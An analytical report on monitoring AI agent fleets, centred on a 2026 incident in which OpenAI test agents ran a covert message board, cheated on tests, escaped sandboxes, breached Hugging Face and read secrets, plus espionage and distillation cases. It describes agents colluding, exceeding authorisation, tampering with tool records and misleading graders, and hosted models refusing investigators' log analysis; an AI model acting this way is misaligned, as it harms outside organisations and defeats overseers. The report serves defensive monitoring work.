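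The third signal was the failure of the store late on 4 July, after sustained heavy traffic from the agents. In effect, the alarm threshold was the server's capacity. A baseline for total requests could have raised an alarm earlier, but we can't tell how much earlier because OpenAI has not published the daily totals. A baseline for each agent might have shown nothing unusual if thousands of agents had each added only a little traffic.

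On 5 July, an alert led staff to discover an unauthorised administrator-level takeover of the store. They shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and launched a rebuilt version early on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

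The leaders of this response did not know about the board or understand its importance, even though an internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had found it on 27 June. An incident record that collected all three findings would have shown that agents in separate runs had been cooperating for six weeks. This is the same problem as adding up small harms across a fleet, except that here the evidence was scattered among different employees.

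### The days without an alert

OpenAI lists no alert between 5 July and 19 July, when the agents did the most damage. The agents restarted their message board on 8 July, found leaked Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and extracted data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

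The remains of the board suggest that a simple fleet-level count would have revealed this activity. The agents wrote messages as folder names in one part of the store's cache. When OpenAI copied that part on 20 July, the copy contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that the agents had sent. Wijk and colleagues sampled the other 18.8 million and estimated that over 90% came from attempts to cheat and less than 5% looked like ordinary use.

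If that estimate is right, ordinary use accounts for fewer than 940,000 of the 20 million entries, so the total was more than 20 times the expected number. Copies of one model change their behavior together, so totals normally vary more than they would if the copies acted independently, but not by enough to hide a twentyfold increase. The estimate is rough because a language model chose the sample and the researchers describe their inspection as initial.

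It is less clear whether individual agents would have stood out. About 18 million entries came from messages or cheating. If 30,000 agents produced them, each made about 600, and installing a large software package might create that many. If only the 1,200 agents on the board produced them, each made about 15,000. OpenAI has not published enough to determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

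A fleet-level baseline would also have needed training data from a period without misuse. The rebuilt store had no history on 6 July, and agents had been writing files to the old one since at least 20 April. A baseline trained on June activity would have drawn on a store that already contained a message board. A rolling baseline started after the rebuild would have done even worse, because the agents were misusing the new store within two days.

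The choice of peer group matters just as much. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. If these agents were compared only with one another, the attackers would have looked normal and the few that refused would have been the outliers. Across the whole fleet of 30,000 agents taking ExploitGym, the 700 attackers would have made up only about 2%.

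Comparing runs by task might work better. Agents turned to the board mostly on tasks that nobody had solved, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part. An operator could therefore watch more closely any long run on a task that other copies keep failing, without needing to know how the agents will cheat.

### Who wrote which message

OpenAI had deliberately given many of its research workloads one shared credential for the store. The credential could show that an agent had written a note, but not which agent, or whether the note came from training or a test.

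OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage, but this did not give each run its own identity. An agent started the next board using requests that needed no credential. OpenAI does not say whether the store's logs recorded which sandbox or network address sent each request.

OpenAI searched the agents' traces for the board's address and found 1,196 that contained it. To work out who had written the board's messages, the outside researchers matched them to the actions in those traces that had posted them. From a sample of 100 messages, they concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the board's traffic. Parts of many traces were missing, so the surviving records covered only slightly more than 90% of the traffic.

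The agents signed messages with names they had made up, which helped somewhat but also caused confusion. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually used by an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. A run number in the store's log would have prevented the mistake.

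The traces were not fully reliable. OpenAI says that no attempt to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. But Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in about 7% of the traces OpenAI gave them, though all the alterations appeared to be small tests. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read some other record. A baseline built from tool calls therefore needs those calls recorded somewhere the agent cannot reach.

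### A flat average that hid a change

After the incident, OpenAI used language models to search the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of severe cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

A fleet average can hide such a change completely. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 runs contain unauthorised communication at both the start and the end of training. At the start, 19 of the 20 involve harmless notes and 1 involves passing on an answer. At the end, the split is 10 and 10. The average is still 2%, but the severe cases have increased tenfold.

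An operator can deal with this by counting severe cases separately, but small counts are noisy. If one severe case per 1,000 runs is normal, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain three or more by chance about 8% of the time, so a small rise is weak evidence of a change. Ten or more would occur by chance in about one in nine million samples. The operator would also have to decide in advance what counts as severe, and in April a note in a package store might not have qualified.

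Another average did rise during one of these training runs. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended shortcuts, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. A monitor tracking that rate could have shown the habit developing before the tests began. OpenAI measured both rates only afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

### Would a reasoning monitor have caught it?

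OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor, which uses language models to check what agents write while they work, would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests.

The claim is credible. To come more than a day before the breach, a page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been using the new board for a day and a half and had taken control of machines outside their sandboxes. They also discussed their plans openly. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered doing it anyway, which a monitor could flag without a subtle baseline.

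Agents that refused to join also left evidence. Some had read the board and described its activity as hacking. Flagging refusers counted against the collusion detector described earlier, but here a refusing agent's trace would have been one of the best warnings available, because it contained a description of the attack with no attempt to justify it.

The claim is still weaker than a test result, because OpenAI used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen, then judged the monitor on the same incident. Detectors nearly always do better on cases that helped to shape them. OpenAI has not published the monitor's recall on other incidents, and the METR and Redwood review did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

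OpenAI has also not published a false positive rate. It reviewed millions of runs after the incident, so even one false page per 10,000 runs would mean hundreds of false pages. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even while they tried to mislead the scorer. Agents that did disguise it might be much harder to catch.

Paging staff earlier might not have changed the outcome either. They received a valid alert on 27 June, understood most of what it meant, and let the run continue.

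### What OpenAI changed

The most important change may therefore be that OpenAI now expects paged staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the 27 June alert as severe, this rule would have led to a pause, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls from roles belonging to the package store. A conventional baseline worked well here because a package store has a narrow job and its roles should rarely make such calls. The agents were acting through the store's identity, so a profile of any single agent would not have shown the change.

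At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. About an hour later, they took control of the machine that hosted the storage. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring and now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The monitors notify staff of less serious alerts, with a target of 30 minutes, and page someone at any hour for the most serious ones. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

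On the network, OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and checks on the volume of traffic through approved connections. It is setting a "common monitoring baseline" for its research systems, meaning a minimum set of logs and alerts rather than a learned description of normal behaviour. Decoys are attractive for a fleet of this kind because they need no record of past behaviour and should cause few false alarms, although agents that explore widely may touch one by accident.

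OpenAI now includes cooperation between separate runs among the behaviors it plans to escalate according to severity. This addresses the failure to pass on what the internal team saw in May. As of the August report, OpenAI was still developing the escalation framework, and it has published no results for any of these changes.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning and no baseline for their behavior. It saw only their effects on its own systems, some of which came through the accounts of real users whose credentials had leaked. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. It has not said which signals they were or how many false alarms the system raises.

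The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the following Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no one was alerted that quickly on the Saturday.

Afterwards, Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct about 17,600 of the attackers' actions in hours, where it would normally have needed days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts:

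| Day in July | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

The busiest day averaged about five actions a minute, which is probably far too few to notice in the traffic of a large public platform. The kind of action was more revealing, because a server that prepares data sets for display does not normally run an outsider's commands or collect passwords for other systems. The counts also start two days before the first breach in OpenAI's timeline, so they probably include actions that Hugging Face recovered later and could not have seen at the time.

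Hosted commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A company that plans to use a language model to examine suspicious traces should check beforehand that the model will analyse them.

Each company had only part of the evidence, so a fleet-level baseline inside either one could not have connected the two sets of records. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, describing an attack by a swarm of AI agents, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Neither knew that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging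 Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the Hugging Face attack, many individual traces showed that something was wrong. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that was closer to a true split-up attack. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

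The attackers built a program that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. The program tracked the whole operation and combined the results from many sessions, so the full plan did not have to appear in any one of them.

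Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure the following day. The correction matters for designing a baseline because thousands of requests per second would have been obvious, whereas a legitimate team of coding agents might also make three per second, or 5,000 in less than half an hour.

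Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says that the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection. This suggests that evidence built up over time, as in a CUSUM. However, Anthropic does not describe the detector or say whether it combined evidence from different sessions or accounts before raising the alarm. Investigators certainly combined such evidence afterwards. Over the next ten days they mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified the organisations affected.

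The attackers' sessions took in large amounts of data and produced comparatively little text, which Anthropic interprets as Claude analysing stolen information. A baseline could usefully include this ratio of input to output, which a monitor could compute for each account without judging whether any request is harmful. But many honest users also ask agents to summarise large files, so the ratio would work only in combination with other signs, such as contact with many unrelated organisations' systems.

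The case supports the premise of Brown and colleagues' experiments, that attackers divide work so that each part looks innocent. It lends less support to any particular detection method. Anthropic announced that it was developing ways to investigate large distributed attacks, which implies that its existing ones needed improvement.

### Accounts that gave each other away

Later cases, which involve distillation (training one model on the answers of another), are clearer examples of detection by comparing accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter because it competes with these companies.

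That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which many legitimate customers would exceed. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt was harmless by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In one campaign, the accounts also synchronized their traffic and shared payment methods.

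Features such as a shared payment method exist only at the fleet level, since they involve more than one account. They are also harder to disguise than the text of a request, because an attacker has to pay for every account somehow. But none of them is conclusive, because a university might pay for a whole class's accounts with one card.

A change in behaviour can also link accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models, so a monitor would have to compare this shift with the rate at which other accounts moved. Accounts that switch at about the same time and keep sending similar prompts are more likely to share an operator.

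Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a larger campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba. Between May and July, Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million a day, or roughly 850 each. Every request contained the same fixed instruction, which would make the accounts easy to group once someone noticed it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

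The bans show that grouping accounts is useful even if it does not stop the activity. But linked accounts do not always belong to one customer. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other companies, because all three bought access through the same resellers. In another case, Anthropic found that an account logged in from the same network addresses as a banned group of accounts. That account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a per-account baseline would have mixed their work together.

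In two weeks of April 2026, a network of dating apps used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. The operators told users that the service was entirely human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and even a perfect review of single conversations would not have revealed the deception or the charges to users. Comparing accounts might show thousands of characters with the same instructions, but a legitimate role-play service could produce the same pattern.

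A baseline for one account would be more useful when an attacker steals that account. The same Anthropic report describes criminals who stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key presumably had a history of ordinary use by its owner, so a sudden change to scanning strangers' systems could have stood out. Anthropic does not say whether anyone noticed such a change.

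### Harm that nobody found

All these cases come from organisations that eventually noticed something. The same limit applies to a separate study in which Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found every one of them, so the study excludes any attacker who divided the work finely enough to avoid attention. The data also don't show how many accounts the safeguards missed.

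The published cases are an even narrower selection. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Nobody can use these cases to estimate how common split-up attacks are, or what precision a detector would have on ordinary traffic. To estimate either, a company would have to investigate a random sample of activity that no detector had flagged.

OpenAI's search of its old records suggests what such a sample might contain. OpenAI found that on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, agents in an unrelated research run had used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small program there. Hugging Face's July disclosure does not mention this, and OpenAI reported it only in August, after the later attack had given the company a reason to look.
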